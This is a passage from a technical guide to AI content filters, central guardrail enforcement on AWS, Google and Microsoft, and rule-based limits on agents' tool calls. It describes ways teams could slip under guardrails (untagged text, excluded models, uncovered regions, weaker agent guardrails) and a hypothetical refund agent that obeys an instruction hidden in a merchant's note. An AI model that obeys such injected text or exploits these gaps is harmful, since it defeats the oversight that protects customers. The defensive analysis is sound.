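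When a filter misses a harmful prompt, the model may still refuse it. Tasawong and colleagues measured this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Without a filter, 91.5% of its responses were safe. When Llama Guard 3 blocked the prompts it classified as harmful, that figure rose to 96.8%, but the share of prompts that got a real answer fell from 79% to 62%. Much of that fall was intended, since many of the prompts were harmful. When the researchers instead passed the flagged prompts to the model with a warning, 94.7% of responses were safe and 69% of prompts got an answer. A team that can tolerate slightly more risk might therefore use the filter to warn the model rather than block prompts.

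### When nobody may read the traffic

All these tests rely on messages with known labels, but live traffic has no labels, and privacy terms may prevent anyone from adding them. Providers offer some customers terms under which nobody at the provider reads their prompts, or the provider does not store them. As Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman explain in *CorrectGuard* (2026), the operator of a filter can then see the filter's decisions but not whether they were right.

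Suppose the bank's filter blocks 10,890 requests. Its report would look the same whether 900 or 9,000 of them were attacks. Customers may complain about false positives, but misses are even harder to find, because a missed attack looks like any other permitted request in the records and the attacker has no reason to report it.

Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tried to estimate these errors without letting a person read the text. They gave a second model each message and the filter's decision, and asked it to predict whether the decision was correct. Like a customer using a commercial filter, the second model had no access to the filter's inner workings.

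They used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, prompt attacks and harmless text, with up to 6,000 examples from each. In every round, they built the second model with examples from 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, to imitate the move from a laboratory test to unfamiliar live traffic. Three open filters stood in for commercial ones. The last column gives the share of decisions that the best version of the second model judged correctly.

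| Filter | False positives | Misses | Decisions that were correct | Decisions judged correctly by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 10% | 59% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 7% | 46% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 6% | 49% | 69% | 83% |

Granite Guardian's decisions were right 58% of the time. The second model raised this to 84%, and it improved the other two filters by 11 and 14 percentage points. The best results came from GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model given an instruction and ten labelled examples. In its simplest form, it found 72% of Granite Guardian's errors, and 75% of the decisions it flagged as wrong were wrong.

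These gains may mainly show that GPT-5.4 is a better filter than a much smaller model. A filter's decision is either "harmful" or "harmless", so calling it wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. This would also help explain why Granite Guardian, the weakest filter, gained the most. A company that could afford to run GPT-5.4 on all its traffic could use it as the filter instead.

The method was also unreliable on unfamiliar data. GPT-5.4 with fixed examples did better than blind trust on 11 of the 13 datasets for Granite Guardian, but on only six for Qwen3Guard. The researchers also trained smaller models for the task, which cost less to run, but one based on Llama 3.1 8B did worse than blind trust for two of the three filters.

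The method could not determine a filter's overall error rate on private traffic, which is what a provider would most like to know. Some versions of the second model gave a probability that each decision was correct. Even in the best case, these probabilities differed from the true accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so a provider that averaged them could badly misjudge its filter's error rate.

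The probabilities were better at ranking decisions by reliability. Depending on the filter, the researchers could accept between 24% and 36% of decisions while keeping the error rate among them to 10%. They suggest sending doubtful decisions to a stronger, more expensive checker. But they used labelled test data to find the cutoff for a 10% error rate, and a provider without labels would have to guess it.

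Some privacy arrangements would also prohibit a second model from reading the text. For that case, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each message with a fingerprint, a string of 3,072 ones and zeros that roughly represents its meaning, with random noise added to make the original harder to recover. Most of the benefit disappeared. Accuracy rose by about 1 point for Granite Guardian and 3 points for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, and fell by half a point for Qwen3Guard. At an error rate of 10%, the researchers could accept 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the other two filters' decisions.

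## How a company imposes one policy on all its applications

A filter has no effect in an application whose team never turned it on. A company with a few AI applications can ask each team what it has configured, but a company with hundreds needs a way for a central administrator to impose a baseline policy. AWS, Google and Microsoft all offer one, but they differ in what happens when headquarters and a department choose different settings for a content filter. AWS applies the stricter setting, Google applies the department's, and Microsoft's filter rules have mostly just reported the difference.

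Suppose the bank's headquarters wants every application to filter violent language, detect prompt attacks and look for customers' personal data. The team that runs the public assistant has no objection. The fraud desk has to read threats, so it wants the violence filter off. The refund team is behind schedule and hasn't configured anything.

### AWS: the strictest setting wins

A large AWS customer usually has many accounts, often at least one for each department, and groups them into units beneath a management account. Central enforcement, generally available since 3 April 2026, follows this structure. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), the administrator works through these steps:

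1. Create a guardrail in the management account.
2. Save a numbered version, which nobody can alter afterwards. To change a threshold later, the administrator saves a new version and points the policy to it.
3. Grant access. The guardrail needs a policy that lets other accounts use it, and the people and programs in those accounts need permission to call it.
4. Write an organisation policy that names the guardrail and its version.
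5. Attach that policy to the whole organisation, to one unit or to a single account.

The next time the refund agent calls a model on Bedrock, AWS looks up the policy that applies to the refund team's account and runs the guardrail on the prompt and then on the answer. The team does not need to change its code. The response includes a record of the enforced guardrail, so the team can confirm that it ran.

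An account's administrator can enforce a second guardrail on everything in that account, and an application can name a third in its request. AWS applies all three, so a department can add protection but cannot remove any. If the violence filter is set to medium in headquarters' guardrail, high in the account's and low in the application's, it runs at high, the strictest level AWS offers. If only the application's guardrail denies a topic, that topic is still blocked.

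Enforcing one policy across the bank gives the refund team filters without any work, but it also blocks letters that the fraud desk's investigators need to read. AWS allows different policies for different parts of an organisation, so the administrator can attach a milder policy to the fraud desk's account and the standard policy to the other departments.

The company could also exempt the model that the fraud desk uses by adding it to the policy's list of excluded models, which overrides the list of included ones. This is riskier because the exemption covers every account under the policy, so any other team in those accounts could avoid the enforced filters by switching to the same model.

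#### Text that a team can exempt

The tags that mark a user's text for AWS's prompt-attack filter also let a team exempt text from headquarters' filters by leaving it untagged. A careless team might tag the customer's question but not the documents that the application fetched to answer it.

The organisation policy determines whether these tags limit what is checked. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* describes two settings, and the administrator chooses between them separately for the team's instructions and for the conversation. "Comprehensive", the default, checks everything regardless of tags. "Selective" checks only the tagged text, but if there are no tags, it checks the whole conversation and none of the instructions.

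AWS's sample policy uses selective checking for the instructions and comprehensive checking for the conversation. This makes sense because a prompt-attack filter could flag a team's instructions as an attack. But if the refund team's code pasted merchants' notes into the instructions without tags, the enforced guardrail would never check those notes.

Older guides describe a single setting called input tags, with the values "honor" and "ignore". AWS's technical reference page *AccountEnforcedGuardrailOutputConfiguration* lists that setting as deprecated. In a tutorial from the preview period, AWS told administrators to choose "ignore" so that teams could not bypass the guardrail, but the sample code below that advice used "honor", which would have left the bypass open for any administrator who copied it.

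#### Regions, and mistakes that stop every model

AWS runs its services in separate geographic regions, and a guardrail works only in the region where the administrator created it. A bank that uses models in Frankfurt and Ireland needs a guardrail in each region and an entry for each in the policy. If a team called a model in Virginia, where headquarters had not set this up, no enforced guardrail would run. The guardrails can also end up with different rules if the administrator tightens one but not the other.

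Enforced guardrails cannot include automated reasoning checks, which test an answer against formal rules. AWS warns in its tutorial that adding one will cause failures when applications run. The bank's mortgage team could use such a check to compare answers with lending rules, but only in its own guardrail, and headquarters could not enforce it.

Other mistakes can cut off access to models altogether. Anyone who calls a model without permission to use the enforced guardrail gets an "access denied" error, according to AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails*. A malformed identifier is worse because it makes every Bedrock call fail across the part of the organisation that the policy covers, as AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns. A single typing error could therefore disable the public assistant, the fraud desk and the refund agent at once.

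Models that do not support guardrails also return errors under enforcement. These include embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning. If the public assistant used an embedding model to find the right page of the fee schedule, a new policy could break its search while the chat model kept working. AWS's sample policy excludes two embedding models, presumably for this reason.

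AWS advises administrators to test permissions from the affected accounts before enforcing the policy, attach it to a few accounts first, and check which policy each account receives. The enforced checks count towards the usage limits of the account that calls the model, so departments should review those limits too.

### Google: the lowest level wins

Google Cloud customers keep their work in projects, which they can group into folders beneath an organisation. A central administrator can set a floor at any of these levels. If two floors conflict, the one set at the lower level takes precedence, so a project's floor overrides its folder's, which overrides the organisation's.

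A project's custom floor can weaken protection even when it is meant to strengthen it. In an example from Google Cloud, a folder requires a filter for malicious web addresses, and a project inside it sets its own floor requiring prompt-attack detection at medium confidence. The project's floor overrides the inherited one, so the project gains attack detection as a requirement but loses the web address filter, whereas AWS would have applied both.

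Disabling a floor in one project is easier than setting one for the whole company. Google's web console can edit floors only for individual projects, so a company has to use an API to set one for a folder or the organisation. Someone with the right role in a project can disable the inherited floor there by choosing an option and clicking save.

#### Checking settings and checking traffic

Floor settings do two separate jobs, and an administrator who turns on only one may believe that the other is running too.

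One use of the floor is to check templates, which are saved sets of Model Armor filter settings that an application can use when it sends text for screening. With this check on, nobody in the project can create or update a template that is less strict than the floor. Existing templates stay in place, although customers on the higher tiers of Google's Security Command Center get a warning about weak ones. The check has no effect on teams that never use a template, such as the refund team, which has configured nothing.

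The floor can also screen live requests to Gemini models without a template. For this screening, the administrator chooses "inspect only" or "inspect and block". The table shows what would happen if a team saved a template that was too weak and a user sent Gemini a message that broke the floor's rules.

| What the administrator turns on | The weak template | The message to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Template check only | Google rejects it | Reaches Gemini unless another filter stops it |
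| Live screening, inspect only | Google accepts it | The floor detects it, but it reaches Gemini |
| Live screening, inspect and block | Google accepts it | The floor blocks it |
| Template check and live blocking | Google rejects it | The floor blocks it |

Headquarters would still miss one of its three goals. Google states that floor settings cannot enforce its checks for personal data, and the template check does not cover them. An administrator could easily assume that floor settings do enforce these checks, because the configuration page offers a personal data option. The bank would have to ask each team to turn on this protection and then find another way to verify that they had.

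Google suits the fraud desk better than AWS does, because the desk's project can have a custom floor that allows threatening letters. But the public assistant's team could use the same freedom to loosen its filters the week before a launch because customers had complained about blocked messages.

### Microsoft: some rules block and others only report

Microsoft's central tool is Azure Policy, a general service for checking how a company has set up its Azure resources. *From Azure Policy to APIM* (Thornton, 2026), a guide for engineers, explains that Azure Policy controls what teams can deploy and how they configure it, and that other tools take over once an application starts calling a model. Azure Policy therefore enforces a rule about violent language indirectly, by checking that the model has a strict enough guardrail, which does the filtering.

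A rule's effect determines how strictly it is enforced. "Deny" blocks a deployment that breaks the rule, while "Audit" allows it and records a violation. The table shows the strongest effect that Microsoft lists for each of several built-in rules.

| Rule | Strongest effect |
|---|---|
| Use only approved models | Deny |
| Restrict which networks can reach the AI service | Deny |
| Turn off access by API key | Deny |
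| Connect through a private network link | Audit |
| Meet minimum filtering levels for prompts | Audit (preview) |
| Meet minimum filtering levels for answers | Audit (preview) |
| Use an allowed filtering mode | Audit (preview) |

Headquarters can use these rules to stop the refund team from deploying an unapproved model, but not from deploying an approved model with weak filters. In November 2026 Microsoft described a wider set of safety rules that covers harmful content, direct and indirect prompt attacks, and custom controls. An administrator should check whether each of these rules offers Deny before relying on it to block anything.

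The approved-models rule needs careful wording because it compares the start of each model's identifier with the company's list. Thornton points out that an entry ending in "gpt-5" therefore also approves GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Adding a slash after "gpt-5" limits the entry to that model and its versions. Microsoft tells administrators to wait at least 15 minutes after assigning the rule before testing whether it blocks a forbidden model, and compliance results can take up to 24 hours.

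#### The Compliance view

The Compliance view that Microsoft introduced in November 2026 shows policy violations from across the company in one place. An administrator can look up a policy to see which resources violate it, and a developer can look up an agent to see which policies it violates. Two other views cover security recommendations and data protection.

An administrator creates a guardrail policy that sets the minimum controls for models, and Azure scans for deployments that fall short. According to Microsoft, a new policy can take up to 30 minutes to appear in the portal, and results arrive only after the scan finishes. The application keeps running with the weak setting until someone clicks "Fix now", which opens the guardrail's settings for editing, and saves a stricter one.

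A policy created this way covers one Azure subscription (a unit of billing and administration) or one resource group within a subscription. A bank with 40 subscriptions would need 40 policies. Microsoft also lets the administrator exempt whole resource groups or single models. That works well for the fraud desk because the exemption is written into the policy, where an auditor can find it.

Anyone with the Owner role on a subscription can create and change guardrail policies there. Many companies give a department that role on its own subscription, so the department could add an exception for itself to the company's policy.

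These guardrail policies set requirements for models, but an agent's own guardrail replaces its model's. The refund team could therefore deploy a compliant model, then build an agent on it with no violence filter. The Compliance view can report on agents as well as models, so the bank should confirm that its safety rules check the agent's guardrail and not just the model's.

#### Rules for tools and network destinations

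Azure's rules on tools and outside addresses work in the same indirect way. Azure Policy checks the settings, while separate controls act when the agent runs (Microsoft, 2026).

*Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) shows how this works for an invoice agent that needs only a finance service and a vendor database. The sample policy allows those two destinations and denies all others by default. But the policy starts in audit mode, so the agent can still contact other addresses until somebody switches it to "Enforced". An administrator who sees "Deny" in the file might think the protection is already working. These network controls were in preview in September 2026 and generally available by late November, according to *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026).

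A company that wants Azure to apply one filter to every call, as AWS does, can route its traffic through a gateway. Thornton describes doing this with Azure API Management, using one rule to limit how much text each application may process and another to send prompts, and optionally answers, for a content safety check. The bank could then set the table's network rule to Deny, which would require models to accept traffic only from approved networks, including the gateway's. This setup takes more work than attaching a policy at AWS, but it filters each call centrally instead of producing a report at the end of the day.

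### Where each department could lose protection

The same three departments end up with different gaps on each platform.

| | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| If headquarters and a department disagree about a filter | Strictest setting applies | Department's floor applies | Department's setting runs, and an audit rule records a violation |
| The refund team configures nothing | Enforced guardrail runs | Inherited floor screens Gemini calls if live blocking is on | Microsoft's default guardrail runs |
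| The fraud desk needs an exemption | Headquarters attaches a milder policy | The project sets a custom floor | Headquarters adds an exception |
| Likely way to fall below the baseline | Use an excluded model or a region without a guardrail | Replace or disable the floor | Give an agent a weaker guardrail than its model |

AWS's rule of precedence gives a company's headquarters the most control over filtering, but a mistake by headquarters can also cause the worst failure, an outage. On Google's or Microsoft's platform, a bad setting is more likely to leave one department with too little protection, which may go unnoticed for longer than an outage would.

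### What it costs to stack filters

When AWS applies three guardrails to one request, any of them can block it. This makes harmful text more likely to be caught, but it also makes a harmless question, such as one about card fees, more likely to be blocked by mistake.

Let each filter wrongly block a share *f* of harmless requests. A harmless request passes one filter with probability 1 − *f*. If the filters make their mistakes independently, it passes all *k* of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so together they wrongly block

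1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

of harmless requests. Three filters at 2% each would block 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. Out of a million harmless requests, that is about 58,800 instead of 20,000. If each filter checked both the prompt and the answer, and all six checks were independent with the same error rate, the figure would rise to 11.4%.

Detection improves by the same logic. If each of three independent filters catches 60% of harmful requests, all three miss only 0.4³, or 6.4%, so together they catch 93.6%.

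Real filters tend to share mistakes, which reduces both the benefit and the drawback of stacking them. The table shows three stacked filters under different assumptions. In the third row, half of each filter's mistakes come from messages that all three misclassify, and the rest are independent.

| Filters | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 2.0% | 60% |
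| Three, with independent mistakes | 5.9% | 94% |
| Three, with half their mistakes in common | 4.0% | 79% |
| Three, with identical mistakes | 2.0% | 60% |

The last row may describe what happens when headquarters, an account and an application all turn on AWS's violence filter. If all three copies use the same classifier, the strictest one blocks everything the others would. AWS still charges for each enforced guardrail according to the safeguards in it. A department would get more for its money by adding a different kind of check, such as a denied topic or a word list for its own product.

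Combining filters from different companies may not help much either. In the test by Tasawong and colleagues, Azure's filter caught 12% of the harmful Burmese prompts and Google's Model Armor caught 25%. Together they would have caught only 34%, even if their mistakes had been independent. A bank with Burmese-speaking customers would still need a filter that works in Burmese.

### What central enforcement does not reach

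A baseline policy covers only the traffic that passes through the system enforcing it. AWS's enforced guardrails apply to calls to models on Bedrock. If a developer at the bank gets an API key directly from a model developer, or runs an open model on a rented server, calls to that model don't pass through the guardrails. A team might do this to avoid the filters, or just to use a model that Bedrock doesn't offer.

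The platforms' own controls also have gaps. AWS's guardrails check a model's answers but not its reasoning blocks, the working that some models write out before they answer, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. If the fraud desk's application showed that reasoning to investigators, they would be reading unfiltered text. Microsoft's Foundry guardrails don't cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. Among agents, they cover only those built in Microsoft's own agent service, so an agent that the bank built elsewhere can appear in Microsoft's inventory without a guardrail. That agent would need Microsoft's separate agent controls or other protection.

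A gateway can cover more systems, but only if their traffic goes through it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. According to Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)*, the gateway covers only new MCP tools that a team creates in the Foundry portal, except those that use one of Microsoft's managed sign-in methods. If the refund team had connected its payments tool before the bank set up the gateway, the gateway would not cover that tool.

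Whether data protection rules apply can depend on how an application signs in. Microsoft's data governance product, Purview, can enforce a company's data rules on a model call when the application passes the identity of a signed-in user. Purview records calls authenticated any other way but does not apply the rules to them. If the bank's refund agent worked through complaints overnight under its own identity, Purview would record what it did without applying the bank's data rules.

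Ordinary IT controls can close some of these gaps. Microsoft gives examples of custom Azure rules that refuse connections to unapproved kinds of service, or any connection that uses an API key. The bank could also block the web addresses of outside model developers on its own network and require approval before a department buys AI services. These controls would still not cover an investigator who photographs a threatening letter and pastes it into a chatbot on a personal phone.

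## How platforms limit what agents may do

A bank's refund agent can do its worst damage by sending money, even if all the text it writes is harmless. To send money, it makes a tool call in a fixed form that gives the tool's name and then labelled values, such as a payment reference and an amount. Software can compare those values exactly with a rule. For example, it can check that an amount of 80 is below a limit of 200 without needing a classifier to estimate a score.

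A gateway can apply a refund limit without the errors that text filters make. But it can check only what the agent's call contains, which doesn't show whether the customer deserved the refund.

### A refund rule in Cedar

AWS lets customers limit what agents may do through Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available in March 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policyを試してみた* by the Japanese developer レオナ. Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source access-control language that AWS developed. When an agent calls a tool, the gateway turns the call into a request containing the caller, the requested action, the gateway being used, and the input values, as the developer blog chaosreload shows.

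A Cedar rule either permits or forbids. It names the caller, action and gateway that it applies to, and it can add a condition on the values. For the bank, a rule might read:

> Permit the refund agent to use the refund tool through the payments gateway when the amount is less than £200.

Suppose the agent has confirmed that a customer paid £80 twice for one train ticket, and it proposes an £80 refund. The gateway first looks for a rule that forbids the call and finds none. It then looks for a rule that permits the call. The caller, tool and gateway all match the rule, and £80 is under its £200 limit, so the gateway passes the call to the refund tool.

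On the next complaint, the agent follows an instruction hidden in a merchant's note and tries to refund £2,000. The caller, tool and gateway match again, but the amount does not meet the condition. No rule permits the call, so the gateway refuses it and AWS logs the decision. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* has customers run nearly the same test, in which a $1,000 limit allows a $500 refund and blocks a $2,000 one.

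AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that one matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules, and that a call matching no rule fails. The bank can therefore stop its agents quickly by adding a single rule. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a rule that disables only the refund tool, one that blocks a suspended user and one that forbids every call through the gateway. The last rule doesn't name a specific gateway, and AWS warns in its tutorial that the service rejects such rules, so the bank should test its emergency rule before it needs it.

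#### What the rule cannot see

The agent fills in the values that the rule checks. Suppose the bank wants refunds to go only to the card used for the payment. If the tool call has one field for the original card and another for the destination, a rule can require the two to match. But a misled agent could enter a fraudster's card in both. A safer tool would accept only a payment reference and an amount, and the bank's payments system would look up the card, so the agent could not enter a different one.

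Cedar also evaluates each call separately, using only the caller, the action, the gateway and the values supplied. An agent could therefore send ten refunds of £190, paying out £1,900 in total, without breaking a £200 limit. To prevent this, the bank needs another component, such as the refund tool, to keep a running total.

To keep its tutorial simple, AWS limits the size of a refund but sets up a gateway that does not check who is calling. AWS tells customers to turn on sign-in checks for real use. A bank that copied the tutorial without adding these checks would let any caller request a refund within the limit.

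When a team types a rule in ordinary language, such as "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars", the service drafts it in the Cedar policy language. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service then compares the draft with the fields that the tool accepts and uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy. By default, AWS refuses to create a flagged rule, though a team can turn off the automated reasoning part of the check.

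### Mixing fixed rules with judgement

A refund limit does not check the text inside a call, such as an email the agent tries to send to a merchant. AWS therefore lets a Cedar rule compare a guardrail's score for the text with a threshold, as Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains. The bank could block any email with a prompt-attack score above 0.8 without changing the agent's code.

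In December 2026 AWS opened the same mechanism to other companies' filters. Gibson (2026), in *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes how it works with Check Point, a security company. The customer chooses which Check Point detectors to use and which agent actions to check. Check Point reports whether it has found an attack, sensitive data or harmful content. AgentCore Policy then applies the customer's rule to that report and permits or refuses the action. The feature is generally available.

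AWS and Check Point both stress that enforcement is deterministic, meaning the same detection result always leads to the same decision. The detection can still be wrong, and if Check Point's classifier misses an attack, the gateway will let it through. But a company can replace a detector that performs badly on its traffic without rebuilding its agents. Check Point published no miss rate or false positive rate with the announcement, so the company would have to compare detectors itself.

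Microsoft says Foundry Guardrails runs on its agent controls, which can also use a language model to make judgements. A team using Guardrails may therefore be using these controls without having set them up separately.

Suppose the refund agent drafts an email telling a customer that the bank will close her complaint unless she accepts £20 today. A fixed rule can confirm that the agent may send email and that £20 is within its limit. A classifier can check for abuse, but the email is polite. To catch the problem, the bank needs a check, such as a language model, that can interpret an instruction like "do not pressure customers to accept less than the bank owes them".

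But a language model may judge the same email differently at different times, and text inside the email could mislead it. The bank should therefore keep its refund limit as a fixed rule and use a model's judgement only for requirements that fields and numbers can't express. Some instructions may need a person to interpret them. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), Shashi Bellamkonda of the research firm Info-Tech notes that a finance department can set a refund limit, but somebody has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

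### How AWS Greenlight checks the rules

Rules that look sensible separately can fail in combination. Suppose a bank gives its agent one tool that refunds up to the amount a customer paid and another that adds a goodwill credit of up to £50. The bank also intends that no customer should get back more than she paid. A customer who paid £80 could still receive an £80 refund and a £50 credit, £130 in total, without either call exceeding its own limit.

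AWS Greenlight, which is still in preview, looks for problems like this before the rules take effect. Pogorelec describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Greenlight blocks the agent from every tool and network destination, and the team chooses which ones to open.
2. The team selects source material, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. A language model uses it to draft rules.
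3. Greenlight translates the rules into mathematical logic. It looks for rules that conflict and for routes by which the agent could reach something outside its approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls each proposed change would block, then approves or rejects it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to an AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that isolates the agent from other systems. Either one enforces the rules outside the agent, which cannot change them.
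6. Later, the team can supply records of what the agent has done, and Greenlight proposes updates for people to review.

In the second step, Greenlight can infer rules from an agent's past behaviour, which AWS presents as a way to capture unwritten practices. But if the refund agent had been paying certain merchants' claims without evidence for months, the model might draft a rule that permits it. The person reviewing the draft therefore also needs to know what the agent should have done.

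The third step is the main difference from AgentCore Policy. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, points out that enforcing rules outside an agent was not new. AgentCore Policy already did it, and so did an open-source toolkit Microsoft released in April 2026. In Dickson's view, Greenlight adds a search through every order in which the agent could call its tools. It also allows rules that depend on what has already happened in a task, so the bank could limit the total of several refunds. And it finds permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and email outside addresses can leak the records.

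#### What "proof" means here

*A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports how Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, used chess to explain automated reasoning. Each piece may move only in certain ways, just as an airline's agent may only cancel, refund or change a ticket. The player then adds a requirement, such as never leaving the king open to capture, and the airline's might be never to leave a passenger stranded. Automated reasoning searches for a counterexample, which is a series of permitted moves that breaks the requirement. One would be the agent cancelling a passenger's old ticket before it had secured a new one. If the search shows that no counterexample can exist, the requirement is proved.

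Testing can't do this because there are too many cases. With five tools, an agent can make 15,625 different sequences of six calls (5⁶), and each sequence can involve any combination of amounts. Automated reasoning treats an amount as an unknown, as in algebra, and covers all its possible values at once. For the bank's two tools, it would check whether any permitted refund and credit could add up to more than the original payment, and would find £80 plus £50 as one example.

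Wheatley's claim that companies will have to test each rule only once holds only while everything else stays the same. If the bank gave its agent a third tool, for waiving overdraft fees, it would have to check new sequences that the old proof did not cover.

AWS has used automated reasoning for more than a decade to determine who can access a customer's resources and whether a storage container is open to the internet. This is good evidence that the mathematics works at scale, but weaker evidence for Greenlight, because AWS's access settings were already written in a precise language. A bank's refund policy may be in an old manual or in the memory of a couple of longtime employees. Dickson similarly says that converting business intentions into formal rules is the harder problem.

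Customers also don't yet know how easily they could switch to another company's product. Bellamkonda notes that AWS has published no terms for exporting Greenlight's policies.

### Automated reasoning on answers

AWS had already applied this kind of logic to text. Its Automated Reasoning checks, a part of Bedrock Guardrails that entered preview in December 2024, test an answer after the model has written it. AWS scientist Byron Cook describes them in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026) as a way to filter out hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact.

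The customer begins by uploading an authoritative document, such as a personnel policy or an operating manual. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* (2024), Bedrock identifies the document's main concepts, breaks the text into small units and translates each one into formal logic. It then checks the translations and combines them into a single model of the policy.

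Suppose the bank's policy is that a replacement card is free for customers aged 65 or over and costs everyone else £5, and the assistant tells a 40-year-old customer that the card is free. The check would extract two claims from the conversation, that the customer is 40 and that the fee is zero, and find that together they contradict the policy. If the customer had never given an age, the check could neither prove nor refute the answer, and the assistant should ask for it.

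In a case study, AWS describes how a company called PitCrew uses the method to check Form ADV, which investment advisers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. PitCrew's agent turns a draft form into claims and tests them against a formal version of the form's rules. It then either marks the form as ready to file or suggests corrections. The method suits this task because the rules are already in writing and the form consists mostly of definite statements.

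In its headline claim, AWS puts the checks' accuracy at "up to 99%", which is again a best case. AWS doesn't define "accuracy" there, and two reasonable definitions give very different results. Suppose the bank's assistant gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong.

| What 99% might mean | Wrong answers that pass | Share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The check judges 99% of right answers and 99% of wrong answers correctly | 5 | 1% |
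| 99% of the answers that the check approves are right, and it approves 9,500 | 95 | 19% |

A buyer should ask AWS which of these it measured and on what documents.

The remaining errors probably come less from the logic than from translating language into it. "Customers may claim within 30 days" could mean 30 days from the purchase or from the delivery. A language model has to choose one, and the solver's conclusions will follow from that choice even if it is wrong. The same caution applies to *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an AWS article that advertises "full coverage" to start-ups at a fraction of the cost of checking by hand, because the coverage is full only for the cases that the formal rules describe.

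### Does a 0.1% error rate ruin a long task?

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made the case for Greenlight with a calculation. If an agent makes an error in 0.1% of its steps, Garman said, it has about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps (Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports the speech). The agent gets each step right with probability 0.999, so the chance of getting all of them right is

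0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

or about 37%, the figure that Lichtenberg gives. Garman was close enough. The assumptions matter more than the two missing points, because the calculation treats errors as independent of each other and counts the whole task as a failure if even one occurs. The table shows what happens when those assumptions or the length of the task change. The average error rate is 0.1% per step in every row.

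| Case | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, independent errors, each one fatal | 37% |
| The same, but the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten | 90% |
| 1,000 steps, with all errors in the hardest tenth of tasks, at 1% per step | 90% |
| 12 steps, independent errors, each one fatal | 99% |

Agents repair some of their mistakes. A coding agent that makes a typing error, for example, usually gets an error message and tries again. Errors also cluster, because an agent that misreads one confusing complaint is likely to make several mistakes on it and none on the next ten. Garman's figure is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast. But it describes some tasks well, especially those with actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending money to a criminal.

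Garman also conflates two kinds of failure. Greenlight stops actions that break a rule, but an agent can follow every rule and still fail, for instance by refunding the wrong one of two £80 payments.

Suppose an agent makes an error on 0.1% of its steps, and one error in five would break a rule. Without a gateway, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. A gateway that enforced the rules perfectly would cut this to zero, a large gain for a bank. The agent's chance of finishing the task correctly would improve much less. If the agent recovered every time the gateway refused a call, its error rate would fall to 0.08% per step and its chance of success would rise from 37% to 45%. If it gave up after a refusal, its chance of success would stay at 37%.

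Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Preethi C N, AWS's director of AgentCore, described the benefit more narrowly as "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". This describes the product better, because AWS promises only that the agent will not break the written rules, not that it will do its job well.

### Where a proved rule can still fail

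Garman said that the logic leaves no chance of misinterpretation, but a counterexample has appeared in AWS's own introduction to Cedar. The stated requirement there is to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule beneath it permits only amounts below $500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. Because the rule is clear, consistent and enforceable, a solver could detect the error only if someone had also given it the original requirement in formal terms.

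A формal proof verifies only its own model and specification, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec*. This objection is old, but it has become more pressing as proofs have become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the formal verification company Runtime Verification, argue that writing the right specification has become the bottleneck now that AI does much of the proving. Dickson applies the point to Greenlight, arguing that a rulebook can be proved consistent and still be wrong.

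AWS addresses this by having people review a drafted rule, and see what it would block, before it reaches the gateway. This should catch a rule that is too strict. If the bank's records included a legitimate refund of exactly $500, a reviewer could see it in the list of blocked calls and correct the rule. A rule that is too loose is harder to notice. If the model drafted a limit of £2,000 instead of £200, the list of blocked calls would be shorter, and a busy reviewer might take that as a good sign. Dickson advises companies to run new rules in a mode that only logs violations and to make a named person responsible for each rule.

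Proofs also rely on tools returning correct results. Suppose the bank requires an identity check before any refund, and Greenlight proves that the agent can never pay out without one. If a faulty identity tool returns "verified" for everybody, the agent will follow the rule and still pay impostors. According to Dickson, AWS's documentation states this assumption and several others. The system can't identify managers unless a rule or a tool call supplies that information. A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another, so a ban on payments to "Acme Ltd" might not stop one to "ACME Limited". Some questions also go unresolved. Dickson suggests that customers treat the assumptions in any "verified, assuming that..." result as a list of things they still have to check.

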